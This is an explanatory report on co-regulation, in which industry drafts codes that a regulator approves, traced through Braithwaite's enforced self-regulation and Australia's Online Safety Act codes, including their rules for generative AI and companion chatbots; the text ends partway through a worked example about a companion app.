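# Industry-drafted codes approved by a regulator, and their use for AI safety

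## What does it mean for industry to write a code and a regulator to approve it?

In co-regulation, an industry and a public regulator share the making or running of rules under a law. Australia has used a form of it for broadcasting, telecommunications and online services. Trade associations draft a code of practice for their sector, and a regulator decides whether to accept it, which Australian statutes call registration. Once a code is registered, the regulator can enforce it.

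Australia made its rules for AI chatbots this way. On 9 September 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered six industry codes, effective 9 March 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia Phase 2 Online Safety Codes registered by eSafety Commissioner* (2025). The codes cover services from app stores to pornography sites, including AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, the codes are meant to prevent these chatbots from having conversations with minors that are sexually explicit or encourage self-harm or suicide. A company that breaches a direction to comply risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

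The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, presented the codes as a success for co-regulation. She said in eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* that they are "drafted by industry, for industry", so the public can be confident that they represent what the technology industry considers proportionate and feasible. A critic could use the same remark against the codes, because what an industry considers feasible may fall short of what children need.

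### Five questions

Schemes of this kind differ in who drafts the rules, who approves them and by what test, what happens if approval is refused, and who enforces the result. In the Australian case, a steering group of associations representing companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo drafted the codes. The Commissioner could register a code only if it provided "appropriate community safeguards". If a draft fails that test, she may write binding rules herself. Australian law calls these an "industry standard", though "regulator-made standard" is clearer, and the power to impose one is the regulator's fallback power. She also enforces the codes and standards. Oddly, Parliament has less of a check on the rules industry drafts than on those the regulator writes. eSafety notes that Parliament can disallow a regulator-made standard but has no scrutiny period for a registered code.

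Co-regulation falls somewhere in the middle of a range that Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, described as running from private ordering, with no resort to law, to delegated rules that the state enforces. For Australian communications law, Lee and Wilding (2021), in *Towards Responsiveness*, define one end as self-regulation, meaning voluntary industry rules with no legislative backing and no regulator to enforce them, and the other as direct regulation, meaning rules that government or a regulator writes.

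Writers divide the ground between pure self-regulation and government regulation differently. The Graham Spry Fund speech *Broadcasting Coregulation and the Public Good* (1999) reserved the word "co-regulation" for systems in which the regulator can intervene when industry's own regulation fails, so the defining feature is that fallback power, not the approval. *Counting the Casualties of Telecom* (2009), by the legal scholar Karen Lee, makes finer distinctions, using labels borrowed from earlier theorists. Self-regulation is "sanctioned" when a group writes rules and the state then formally approves them, "mandated" when the state hands the job to industry, and "coerced" when industry acts under the possibility of state intervention. Australia's online codes fit all three labels, because the Commissioner must ask industry for a draft, decides whether to register it, and can replace it.

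### Braithwaite's original: one company, one rulebook

The best-known early version of the idea comes from the criminologist John Braithwaite. His paper *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) starts with the shortage of inspectors. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Companies could clearly police themselves better than the state could, but they would not necessarily do so. Braithwaite thought that voluntary schemes failed wherever good conduct cost money over the longer term.

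Under his remedy, the government would compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. After citizens' groups had a chance to comment, an agency would approve the rules or send them back if they were too lax. It could not approve rules that fell below minimum standards set by the legislature. The company would pay for its own independent inspection group, and government inspectors would check that the group was tough enough. If management overruled the group, the compliance director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence.

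Braithwaite denied that any of this was radical. He pointed to American coal mines, where companies already wrote their own plans for roof support, ventilation and dust control, and a federal agency approved them. Officials told him that most approvals took a couple of person-days, although an unusual plan could take thirty. About ninety per cent of the dust plans were agency questionnaires that the company had filled in. This suggests that approving plans need not take much staff time, but also that much of the tailoring, which was the main reason for having each company write its own rules, had by then become form-filling.

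A decade later Braithwaite and the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres reworked the article as a chapter of *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992). They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and light intervention and escalate when an industry performs badly. Enforced self-regulation became one of the middle steps in that escalation, in which a company proposes its own standards to avoid "harsher (and less tailored) standards" from the state. They offered it as one option whose worth depends on context, and they distinguished it from coregulation, in which an industry association regulates its members and government oversees or ratifies the arrangement. Their example was an Australian code for supermarket checkout scanners, which retailers negotiated with the Trade Practices Commission and consumer groups. Under the code, shoppers got an item free if it scanned at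 the wrong price.

| | Voluntary self-regulation | Enforced self-regulation | Australia's online codes | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts? | Industry | Each company, for itself | Trade associations, for a sector | Government or a regulator |
| Who approves? | No public body | A public agency | The eSafety Commissioner | Parliament, or a regulator using powers from Parliament |
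| By what test? | Industry's own | Stringency, above a legislated minimum | "Appropriate community safeguards" | The terms of the statute |
| What follows a refusal? | Nothing to refuse | Redrafting, or harsher state rules | Possibly a regulator-made standard | Nothing to refuse |
| Who enforces? | Industry, if anyone | Company inspectors, with the state behind them | The Commissioner | The state |

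Most later schemes, including all the Australian ones described here, use a single code for a sector, but many of Braithwaite's arguments depend on each company having its own. A rule for one company can be short and specific, and the agency can change it without worrying about setting a precedent for others. A sector code has to fit large and small firms alike, which was his complaint about ordinary government rules. But he expected companies to copy blocks of text from one another and from their trade associations, so the two models would probably have become similar anyway.

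### Australian law in the 1990s

The Broadcasting Services Act 1992 left programme classification and complaint handling to industry codes, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's page *Broadcasting Services Act*. In its explanatory memorandum, which Lee and Wilding quote, the government warned of the "social costs" of formal regulation and wanted industry to have room for a "flexible and responsive approach" to the community's demands. A 1997 Act took a similar approach to telecommunications. Its statement of policy, reproduced in Galexia's *Consumer Protection in the Communications Industry* (2008), called for "the greatest practicable use of industry self-regulation". The Act's objects also included providing "appropriate community safeguards", which later became the deciding test for the chatbot codes.

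Lee's history of the telecommunications scheme traces it to a dispute over complaints and a national competition policy, rather than directly to Braithwaite's theory. In the early 1990s a group of small businesses, the "Casualties of Telecom", complained that Telecom, the state-owned telephone company, had left faults on their lines unrepaired. Telecom later admitted recording customers' calls without consent. Austel, the regulator at the time, took no formal enforcement action and relied on better complaints guidelines, which Telecom redrafted with help from an accounting firm, an industry ombudsman and Austel itself. Around the same time, a national competition inquiry persuaded Australia's governments that they should regulate no more than the public interest required, and industry codes suited that policy. Lee found no analysis from the period showing that industry had more expertise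 than government or could do the work more cheaply. Superior expertise would have been hard to show in the complaints affair, because a Telecom manager had said publicly that the company's own staff could not fix the problems.

Parliament enacted a compromise. Consumer groups got enforceable codes and a regulator with a fallback power, while industry got the right to draft first, with at least 120 days to do so when the regulator asked for a code. Approval also served a constitutional purpose, because a public official's decision to accept the code helps make it law and not just a private agreement. Lee points to Australian case law suggesting that Parliament cannot give rule-making power to private bodies without some means of legislative oversight. Braithwaite had encountered a similar concern in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 1936 struck down a law that let coal producers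 set prices and wages.

The model then spread to internet providers in 1999 and to online content services in 2007, and the Online Safety Act 2021 extended it to the wider online industry. Lee and Wilding observed in 2021 that, after nearly three decades of use, nobody had comprehensively reviewed the conditions a code must meet for registration.

### What supporters claim for it

Supporters say that industry knows more and drafts faster than the regulator, and that the regulator's approval stops companies from simply writing rules that suit them.

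According to Lee (2025), in *Engaging Industry in Co-Regulatory Rule-Making*, the most common of these claims is that companies understand their own operations, and what a rule would cost them, better than a regulator can at a reasonable cost. Lee interviewed telecommunications companies about the drafting of their 2019 consumer code and found that the participants pooled a good deal of knowledge. But many small firms never took part, and she suggests that the model may suit sectors made up of relatively few medium or large companies. Companies may also withhold knowledge from the draft, since one that knows of a cheap and effective safeguard has little reason to volunteer it if the regulator would not think to ask.

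To show how his scheme could save time, Braithwaite imagined that researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen. Under ordinary regulation, everyone waits while the government argues with the most reluctant firms. Under his scheme, every company must write new rules at once, and the willing majority can follow theirs while the agency negotiates with the rest. A sector code loses most of this advantage because the willing companies have to wait for the association to agree on a text. The policy group Reset.Tech Australia, in *Does digital co-regulation function in children's best interests?* (2024), adds that the least able participant tends to dictate what the code contains. In Australia in 1994, the communications minister turned to an advisory committee on telephone privacy because legislation was not coming and something was better than nothing. But work on a code for moving mobile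 customers between companies began in 1995, and industry had still not adopted one when the new Act took effect two years later.

The third claim concerns regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry's interests over the public's. If companies write the rules, the obvious protection is the regulator's power to refuse them, and Australian regulators do use it. ACMA, the communications and media regulator, refused a revised commercial television code that broadcasters submitted in March 2025, mainly over alcohol advertising. But a regulator has to notice a problem before it can refuse a code. Braithwaite conceded that company lawyers would spend more time on their rules than any government employee would, and that some provisions would slip through without the agency grasping their effect. He had no satisfactory answer, except that businesses evade government-written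 rules too. This is a difficulty for the whole model, because a regulator that doesn't know enough to write a good code may not know enough to recognise a bad one. Ayres and Braithwaite's partial solution was to include public interest groups in the process, with access to information and the power to act if the regulator did not.

### Codes and the crime of failing to prevent harm

A code can matter in a criminal court as well as to a regulator. A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence when it does not stop a specified harm, though it usually has a defence if it took reasonable or adequate steps. Under the United Kingdom's Bribery Act 2010, for example, a company is guilty if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such conduct. The prosecutor need not show that the directors knew about the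 bribe, so the argument is largely about what the company did beforehand. A proposal in Australia would create a failure-to-prevent offence for AI.

Phrases like "reasonable steps" leave that argument open. Suppose a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, faced trial because someone had used its model to cause a disaster. The court would have to decide how much testing before release was enough and which warning signs should have delayed the launch. Without an agreed text, it would depend on expert witnesses. Braithwaite described this problem in company accounting. Many countries required accounts to be "true and fair", but defendants could easily find eminent accountants to call their practices acceptable, because every accountant had a different idea of what the words meant. Legislatures could write tighter definitions, but no single detailed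 set would suit both a corner shop and a bank. He proposed that each company write its own accounting rules and that any breach of the approved version be punishable.

An approved code could do the same for AI safety, though it might help either the prosecution or the defendant. Breaching the code could be strong evidence of guilt or an offence in itself. Alternatively, the law could protect the defendant through a safe harbour, which treats anyone who follows a given code as having met the legal duty. Braithwaite's model had elements of both, because he assumed that the state would prosecute companies only for breaking their own rules. He left victims free to sue for damages, and relied on those suits and a vigilant regulator to restrain companies whose experiments went wrong. A safe harbour in criminal law makes the regulator's approval much more important, because the developer would have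 no criminal duty to prevent a danger that both the drafters and the regulator overlooked.

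## How were Australia's online safety codes drafted, refused and registered?

Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, asked industry to draft codes under the Online Safety Act 2021 in two rounds that ran between 2022 and 2025. The first round covered the worst material online, such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist propaganda, and the second covered pornography and other content unsuitable for children.

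### The procedure in the Act

The *Online Safety Act 2021* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2021) sets out the procedure in Division 7 of Part 9 (sections 132 to 150). Section 135 divides the online industry into eight sections. Six are social media, search engines, app stores, hosting companies, internet providers, and the makers and sellers of equipment. The other two are "relevant electronic services" (messaging) and "designated internet services" (apps and websites). Relevant electronic services let people communicate through email, instant messaging, dating sites or online games. Designated internet services include most other apps and websites, as well as cloud storage.

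The process starts when the Commissioner, under section 141, sends a written request for a code to a body that she is satisfied represents a section of the industry. The notice lists the matters the code must deal with and sets a deadline at least 120 days away. She can extend the deadline and set interim targets, such as a preliminary draft within 60 days. If a section has no such body, section 141A lets her announce that she would probably ask one for a code if it existed, then wait at least 60 days for one to form.

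The associations write the draft and run the consultation on it. Section 140 requires them to publish a draft, give the public and companies in that section of the industry at least 30 days to comment, and consider the comments. They must also consult the Commissioner. Section 140 does not expressly require another consultation if they later change the draft, so the enforceable text can differ a good deal from the one people commented on.

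Section 140 also requires a code to provide "appropriate community safeguards" for any matter of substantial relevance to the community. Division 7 does not define the phrase. If a draft meets the section's requirements, the Commissioner "may" register it, which eSafety treats as a discretion, not a duty. The section does not let her edit a draft, so she can only accept it, refuse it, or explain what is wrong and wait for another version. After registration, section 142 requires industry to change a code by replacing it, not by amending it.

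Section 145 gives the commissioner the fallback power to make a standard. She can use it after refusing to register a code, or when the associations ignore her request, miss an interim target or produce a draft without appropriate safeguards. Once a code has been on the register for 180 days, she can also make a standard if she finds the code deficient, asks the drafters to fix it and is not satisfied with the result. In every case she must consider a standard necessary or convenient, and section 148 requires her to publish a draft for at least 30 days of comment. The minister can direct her in writing on how to use this power, but section 140 contains no such provision for registering codes.

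A company that breaks a standard can face a civil penalty straight away under section 146. If it breaks a code, the Commissioner must first direct it to comply under section 143, and it faces a penalty only if it breaches that direction. Industry therefore has a reason to prefer a registered code even when a standard would impose the same requirements.

The maximum penalty for breaching either a code or a direction is 30,000 penalty units. HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) gives the maximum for breaching a code as A$9.9 million, while eSafety (2026) gives A$49.5 million for breaching a direction. The first figure is the base amount, at A$330 a unit. The second is five times that, the most a court can impose on a company under Commonwealth law. The penalties were smaller when the first codes appeared. In 2023 eSafety put the maximum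 at nearly A$700,000 a day for continuing breaches.

### The first round, 2022 to 2024

Section 137 required the Commissioner to make reasonable efforts to have a code for each section of the industry within six months, or a standard within twelve. The Act commenced on 23 January 2022, so those targets fell in July 2022 and January 2023. She registered the first codes in June 2023 and the standards in June 2024. The six-month target was hardly realistic, because she sent the notices on 11 April 2022 and had to allow at least 120 days for drafting, which ran into August.

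In September 2021, before the notices, eSafety published a paper with 11 policy positions on what the codes should contain, according to its *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*. Six trade associations formed a steering group to oversee the drafting. Inman Grant first gave them until 9 September 2022 and then, in June, extended the deadline to 18 November. They submitted eight drafts by then, each with a shared set of "head terms" and a schedule for one section of the industry.

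On 9 February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner wrote to the industry associations that, in her preliminary view, none of the eight draft codes was likely to qualify for registration. InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns* reported her objections that all eight drafts had problems with reporting times, and that all but the internet providers' code had problems with detecting and removing the most serious material.

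Some of the faults were easy to miss. The Act refers to end-users in Australia, but seven of the drafts protected "Australian end-users", which the head terms defined as people ordinarily resident in Australia. A tourist in Sydney would therefore have had no protection. Under the social media and messaging drafts, some services would have had six months to answer a request for a compliance report, and other clauses delayed the start. Inman Grant calculated that no such report would have been due until at least 18 months after registration. She asked for a two-month limit.

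Her letters also show how she interpreted the undefined test. She compared the drafts with current industry practice, available technology and rules abroad. She also held that a code could provide appropriate safeguards only if companies could implement it and she could enforce it, so she could object to vague wording as well as weak duties.

The associations resubmitted all eight codes on 31 March. On 31 May the eSafety Commissioner decided to register five of them and refused the messaging code and the apps and websites code. The number of objections in February was a poor guide to the result. The equipment code passed after revision, although InnovationAus had counted eight problem areas in its earlier draft, the most of any, compared with only four in the messaging draft.

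Inman Grant reserved her decision on the search engine code. eSafety said the draft was no longer fit for purpose because search companies were building generative AI into their products. She asked for a new version within four weeks. The associations submitted one on 14 August, and she registered it on 12 September.

### Why two drafts failed

The main dispute was over whether companies should have to check private files and messages for known child sexual abuse material, meaning material that a specialist organisation has already examined and verified. The organisation turns each image or video into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and online services can compare the hashes of their users' files with the organisation's list of hashes. This method, called hash matching, finds copies of known material but cannot detect new images.

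The apps and websites code required high-risk services to look for known abuse material, but it exempted online file and photo storage such as Apple's iCloud, Google Drive and Microsoft's OneDrive. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for refusing the code cited research that distributors of abuse images misused image hosts and online storage sites more often than other kinds of website. Users could share material simply by sharing their login details. eSafety had proposed a detection requirement during drafting, but the associations replied that they could not agree "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings".

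eSafety answered that hash matching tools do not review the actual content of a file, and that some major storage services already used them. That made it hard to argue that detection was impractical. It did not entirely dispose of the privacy objection, since the service still has to check files that a customer has never shared with anyone. Nor is the technique foolproof. eSafety's February letters described the risk of false positives as minimal, but guidance in the registered social media code warns that hash lists "are not infallible" and that an error can have serious consequences for a user.

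eSafety also refused the draft for two other reasons. The draft did not require storage companies to invest in finding or deterring new abuse material. eSafety accepted that many of the tools for this had not yet been proven at scale, but thought this was a reason to require investment. The draft also excused storage companies from enforcing their own rules when they considered themselves incapable of reviewing the reported files. eSafety worried that companies would judge their capability by their existing systems and make no effort to redesign them, so a company could have fewer obligations because it had built a service it could not inspect.

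eSafety refused the messaging code for similar reasons. It said even the revised draft did not require email services, or some partially encrypted messaging services, to detect and flag known abuse material. Inman Grant acknowledged that industry had made significant amendments since February, but called these basic requirements "non-negotiable".

### What changed in the social media code

The Commissioner registered the social media code, and its successive versions show what she gained by not accepting earlier drafts. The code sorts services into three tiers by risk and places the most duties on Tier 1, which includes Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The first column of changes below comes from Inman Grant's description of the November draft in eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023). The final column comes from the registered text, eSafety's *Social Media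 Services Online Safety Code (Class 1A and Class 1B Material)* (2023), and from eSafety's reasons for accepting it.

| Subject | Draft of November 2022 | Objection of February 2023 | Registered code, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users covered | People ordinarily resident in Australia | The Act refers to people in Australia | Same phrase, "Australian end-users", with a new definition: end-users in Australia |
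| Detecting known terrorist material | Only "very large" Tier 1 services | All Tier 1 services could reasonably do it | All Tier 1 services |
| Investing in detection | Known abuse material, and videos and images promoting a terrorist act | New abuse material does immense harm and should count | Known and new material of both kinds |
| Assessing risk | Companies decide how much weight each factor gets | They may underestimate their own risk | Equal weight for each factor, unless a company can justify another method |

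The change on terrorist material mattered most for services just below the largest. Inman Grant named Snap, TikTok and Yubo as companies that would probably be in Tier 1 but might not count as "very large". The draft would not have required such companies to look for known terrorist material. The registered code required them to have some system for detecting, flagging or removing it, or for limiting users' ability to post it.

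She also pointed out that the draft fell short of voluntary principles on child sexual abuse that Snap, TikTok, Yubo, Meta and YouTube had already endorsed. Those principles included combating new abuse material as well as known images. Industry was offering less in an enforceable code than some of its largest members had promised voluntarily. This is some of the clearest evidence in the first round that the associations' draft was an opening offer, and not simply their best judgement of what was feasible.

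The power to refuse did less to raise the standard of performance. She had asked for investment in "systems and processes and technologies", but the registered text reads "systems, processes and/or technologies", so one of the three may be enough. The investment duty has no minimum amount, and a company can meet it by, for example, researching new tools or giving money or technical help to an organisation that works against abuse material. For known terrorist material, the code suggests keyword searches, hashing and machine learning, but lets the company choose and sets no target for how much of the material the system should detect.

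Companies also continued to assess their own risk. In its *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the social media code, eSafety conceded that this left "some uncertainty" about which tier a service would fall into. It accepted the arrangement because the code requires a company to choose the higher tier when in doubt, and because social media services vary so much.

### From a refused draft to a standard

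eSafety refused to register the messaging code and wrote a standard instead. The draft of November 2022 required only "very large" Tier 1 services to look for known abuse material. In its *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), eSafety asked the associations to extend this requirement to all Tier 1 services, encrypted services and the draft's "closed communication" services. eSafety refused the revised draft because it still had gaps for email and partial encryption.

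The standard requires higher-risk messaging services to detect and remove known abuse material and known terrorist material where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. Some services must also have ways to disrupt and deter the spread of new material. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), companies do not have to scan texts, emails or messages for anything except verified material. End-to-end encrypted services, whose operators cannot read users' messages, also do not have to weaken their encryption or build a way to decrypt the messages.

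That last limit resembles one in industry's own draft. The head terms said the codes would not require anyone to "render methods of encryption or other information security measures less effective". Inman Grant objected to the phrase about other security measures because almost any company could use it as an excuse. Refusing the draft let her write a standard with the detection duty she wanted and without that phrase. She still kept the protection for encryption, and another that spares companies from having to build systemic weaknesses into a service.

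The two standards also came into force about a year later (22 December 2024) than the first five registered codes (16 December 2023). During that year, a registered code required large social media companies to look for known abuse images, while storage and messaging services had no equivalent code or standard. A regulator deciding whether to refuse a draft has to weigh that delay against the gaps in the draft.

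### The second round, 2024 to 2026

Inman Grant started the second round on 1 July 2024, ten days after registering the standards. This time she sent notices to five associations, with a deadline of 19 December. She extended it to 28 February 2025, and later gave the app store drafters another month. eSafety attributes the extensions to industry's requests for time to consider regulatory developments in Australia and abroad, including the new minimum age for social media.

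By then eSafety had been commenting on drafts since October. In April 2025 Inman Grant told the associations that none of the submitted codes gave children enough protection. The drafts relied largely on parents to turn on safety settings that she thought should be on by default. Several important codes had no age assurance (any method of checking or estimating a user's age), so a service might have protections for children without knowing which users were children. She also found too little in the drafts about sexualised conversations with AI chatbots.

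In May the associations submitted revised codes, which now numbered nine. One was limited to the "core features" of social media. On 27 June Inman Grant registered the codes for search engines, hosting companies and internet providers. She asked for changes to the other six, including stronger protections around AI companions. eSafety reported that industry had said the week before that it would try to make some of these changes. Inman Grant aimed to decide by the end of July and said she would otherwise move to standards. She registered all six on 9 September.

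The table shows both rounds, with the time since the formal notices rounded to the nearest month. The first-round dates come mainly from eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* and its account of that round.

| Step | First round | Months | Second round | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal notices | 11 April 2022 | 0 | 1 July 2024 | 0 |
| Original deadline | 9 September 2022 | 5 | 19 December 2024 | 6 |
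| Drafts submitted | 18 November 2022 | 7 | 28 February 2025; app stores 27 March | 8–9 |
| Preliminary view that none qualified | 9 February 2023 | 10 | April 2025 | 9 |
| Deadline for revised drafts | 31 March 2023 | 12 | 20 May 2025 | 11 |
| First registrations | 16 June 2023 (five codes) | 14 | 27 June 2025 (three codes) | 12 |
| Last registrations | 12 September 2023 (search) | 17 | 9 September 2025 (six codes) | 14 |
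| Refusals | 31 May 2023 (two drafts) | 14 | None | – |
| Registered codes in force | 16 December 2023 and 12 March 2024 | 20 and 23 | 27 December 2025 and 9 March 2026 | 18 and 20 |
| Standards registered | 21 June 2024 | 26 | None | – |
| Standards in force | 22 December 2024 | 32 | None | – |

The second round was not much faster than the first. In each round, most of the codes were registered about 14 months after the notices and became binding six months later. The second round did avoid the long delay that followed the refusals in the first. The first-round totals leave out the months of discussion before April 2022, so they understate how long the work took.

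### Who wrote the codes, and who had a say

The six associations in the first round represented mobile phone companies, software makers, telecommunications companies, consumer electronics suppliers, digital platforms and the games industry. Only two of them, the Communications Alliance and the Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI), drafted the social media code, while five worked on the messaging code. The software makers' association, BSA, was no longer among the drafters in the second round, according to *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025). The associations hold the copyright in the first-round codes, and readers need the associations' permission to copy the registered social media code, except where copyright law allows copying.

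DIGI and the Communications Alliance led the drafting. DIGI's founding members include Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose storage services the refused code would have exempted from looking for abuse material. These companies were among those with the most to gain from the exemption, but their membership does not show that they wrote it.

The public could first comment in September 2022. iTnews' *Online industry safety code drafts go public* reported that submissions closed on 2 October, about a month after AMTA's *New online safety industry codes* announced the consultation. This period was barely longer than the Act's minimum, though the draft contained head terms and eight separate codes. Respondents included ACCAN, the national body for communications consumers. The associations published the submissions and their replies.

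People outside the industry criticised both the content and the process. The internet engineer Mark Nottingham wrote that the associations had "tunnel vision" and treated technology as a corporate creation, although the Act also covers personal websites and free tools. He thought the categories would hinder new kinds of service and favour established companies. A regulator might easily miss this kind of problem, because a trade association can represent its members faithfully and still write rules that suit them better than their future competitors.

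The drafts sent to the Commissioner in November 2022 stayed private for three months. Senator David Shoebridge of the Greens argued in a parliamentary hearing that the public had a right to see them. In late February 2023 the associations released them along with the Commissioner's objections, then consulted again on revised drafts. The Internet Association of Australia's *Revised Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry, Phase 1* (2023), a submission from an association outside the steering group, is dated 23 March, eight days before the final deadline.

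In the second round, the associations held their public consultation in October and November 2024, along with roundtables for interested groups. The Commissioner raised her objections the following April, and registered the last six codes about ten months after the consultation. eSafety noted that respondents, like the Commissioner, had called for several layers of protection, but the changes that settled the final text came from later exchanges between eSafety and industry.

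For the two standards, eSafety ran the consultation itself. It emailed 201 organisations and individuals, held one roundtable for industry and another for civil society groups and academics, and received 51 written submissions. Companies could still argue against a requirement, but eSafety now controlled the drafting.

### The associations' own account

The fullest account from industry is a submission by DIGI (2024) to a government review of the Act. DIGI called the first round "a considerable co-regulatory achievement" and praised its working relationship with eSafety. It said that more than 285 industry participants were involved over 21 months. The official timetable covers only 14 months, so DIGI's figure must include much of the discussion before the formal notices.

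DIGI's main complaint was that the Act's minimum of 120 days was unrealistic for drafting eight codes at once, a much larger task than similar schemes had set the broadcasting and telecommunications industries. It thought 12 to 18 months would be reasonable. DIGI also asked the government to delay the second round until the review had finished, or at least to allow 12 months for drafting. Its submission is dated 1 July 2024, the day Inman Grant sent out the new notices with a deadline less than six months away. After extensions and rewrites, the last codes took a little over 14 months.

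Another difficulty was deciding which material the codes covered. They apply to material that Australia's film and games classification system would ban or restrict to adults. DIGI said companies could not easily make such judgements about huge amounts of online content, particularly as eSafety had given them neither guidance nor a database of its decisions. DIGI was objecting partly to the Act, which ties the codes to the classification system, and partly to the lack of information that only the regulator could supply.

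DIGI blamed the two refusals on the design of the Act. It argued that the messaging category and the apps and websites category were the broadest and most varied of the eight, so no single code could meet the Commissioner's demands for every service in them. For apps and websites, it was hard even to identify who should represent the industry. An online shop, a pornography site and a photo storage service have little in common. Australia's scheme was also unusually wide. DIGI noted, for example, that comparable European and British laws leave out email.

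But the refused apps and websites code had already dealt with that variety by putting storage services in their own group with their own duties, and Inman Grant objected to what those duties left out. The associations could have added a detection duty for storage without imposing it on online shops. They declined because they disagreed with the duty, as their reply about privacy shows. The breadth of the categories made drafting harder, but it does not explain why the associations refused the change that would have met her main objection.

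Other parts of DIGI's submission support this reading. DIGI described "a considerable gap" between industry and the Commissioner over which services should proactively look for illegal material, and long debates about whether her expectations were realistic. In hindsight, DIGI thought more early consultation could have given both sides a common understanding of her non-negotiable measures. At the start of the second round, eSafety published a new paper, *Development of Phase 2 Industry Codes under the Online Safety Act*, which set out lessons from the first round and principles for drafting. Nine months later, none of the drafts industry had submitted met the Commissioner's requirements.

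## What do the Australian codes require of AI services, and have they been enforced?

Most of the rules for stand-alone AI services are in both industry's second-round code for apps and websites and in the 2024 standard that Inman Grant wrote for the same services. The code covers content unsuitable for children, and the standard mainly covers the worst material online.

The code and the standard address harmful content, not dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Neither requires a developer to test whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, to protect the model from theft, or to make sure people can shut it down. The provisions closest to those subjects cover instructions for violence. The code restricts children's access to instructions for killing or seriously injuring someone, and the standard requires some AI services to prevent outputs that instruct people in terrorist acts.

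### How the code sorts AI services

The apps and websites code, published as eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025), has a category for "high impact" generative AI. A service belongs in it if people can use a machine learning model to produce material and the model is capable of generating any of five restricted kinds. eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), which contains the terms common to all the second-round codes, lists the five:

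- online pornography
- high-impact descriptions of sexual activity
- material that encourages or explains suicide, self-injury or eating disorders
- high-impact images of violence
- instructions for serious violence

A service falls outside the category if its controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial". The regulator, eSafety, says in its guidance, *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), that a risk is immaterial if its consequences are insignificant or its likelihood is very low. It adds that the consequences are almost always significant, so in practice only the likelihood matters. For a general-purpose model, eSafety expects filters on the training data, users' prompts and the model's outputs. But it says that even general-purpose services that clearly prohibit this material usually carry some risk that users will get around the safeguards. There is no numerical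 threshold, so the provider has to judge how rarely its filters must fail.

| Service | How the code treats it | How it gets a risk tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone companion app or chatbot | High impact generative AI, unless the risk is immaterial | Assesses itself, but is automatically Tier 1 for material it mainly exists to generate | Age checks in Tier 1; age checks or blocking in Tier 2 |
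| General-purpose chatbot with very effective controls | Outside the high impact category | Usually assesses the risk that children will encounter pornography or self-harm material | Depend on the tier |
| Model supplied to businesses for their own services | "Enterprise" service | Automatically Tier 3, the lowest | No risk assessment |
| Site where users upload and share models | "Model distribution platform" | Has no tier | Terms of use, enforcement of those terms, a contact point |

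AI companions built into other services come under separate codes, eSafety's *Schedule 4* (2026) for social media and eSafety's *Schedule 5* (2025) for messaging, gaming and dating. One of eSafety's main objections to the drafts in June 2025 was that they did not extend the chatbot measures to these services, according to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025). The final codes extend them, but only to features designed to simulate a friendship or intimate relationship, which the codes distinguish from assistants meant for completing tasks or answering factual questions.

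The enterprise category matters most to companies that build large models. When a developer supplies a model for another business to build into an app, the code puts the developer's service in the lowest tier and leaves the main duties with whoever runs the app. Distribution platforms also have light duties. They must tell customers to obey Australian content law, act against those who do not, and report to eSafety on request. Under the code's guidance, a platform's existing contract terms may be enough. Anything that people generate elsewhere with a downloaded model does not count as part of the platform.

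### What each tier requires

A Tier 1 generative AI service must check users' ages, either before they enter the service or before they can generate the restricted material, and block those it identifies as children. The checks are required only "where technically feasible and reasonably practicable", and the company must monitor how well they work. The company does not have to stop the model from producing the material for adults.

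A Tier 2 service must either check ages in the same way, or prevent the model from generating the material, test the model regularly and fix any problems the tests reveal. None of the code's measures for high impact generative AI apply in Tier 3, so a company that rates its own risk as low has little to do beyond recording its reasons.

Services in the upper two tiers must also enforce clear terms of use, let people report material, employ enough qualified safety staff and tell eSafety about changes that significantly affect the risk. Tier 1 services must also provide a complaints tool, review each year how quickly staff deal with reports, and publish a page of safety information that includes counselling contacts. If eSafety asks, a company in either tier has two months to report on its compliance and justify its choices. eSafety cannot make its first request until the code has been in effect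 for a year, on 9 March 2027.

The drafters listed acceptable age checks, including photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks, digital identity systems and confirmation by a parent. Asking users to state their own age is not enough, and neither is a contract term that bans children.

### A companion app with 160,000 Australian users

Suppose a company runs a stand-alone companion app with 160,000 monthly users in Australia, about the number eSafety gave for Character.ai in June 2025. The company estimates that 5 per cent of them, or 8,000 people, are under 18. Its filters stop most sexual conversations, but users often get around them. The likelihood of restricted material is therefore not "very low", and the app counts as high impact generative AI.

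The company must next identify the app's main purpose. An app sold for erotic role-play could fall into Tier 1 automatically for sexual material. If the app is sold for general companionship, the company must rate the risk that Australian children will generate each of the five restricted kinds of material. For this rating, it needs a written method, assessors with relevant expertise and a record of its reasons. The factors in the rating include users' ages, the app's purpose, its existing controls and the number of Australian account holders, overall and under 18.

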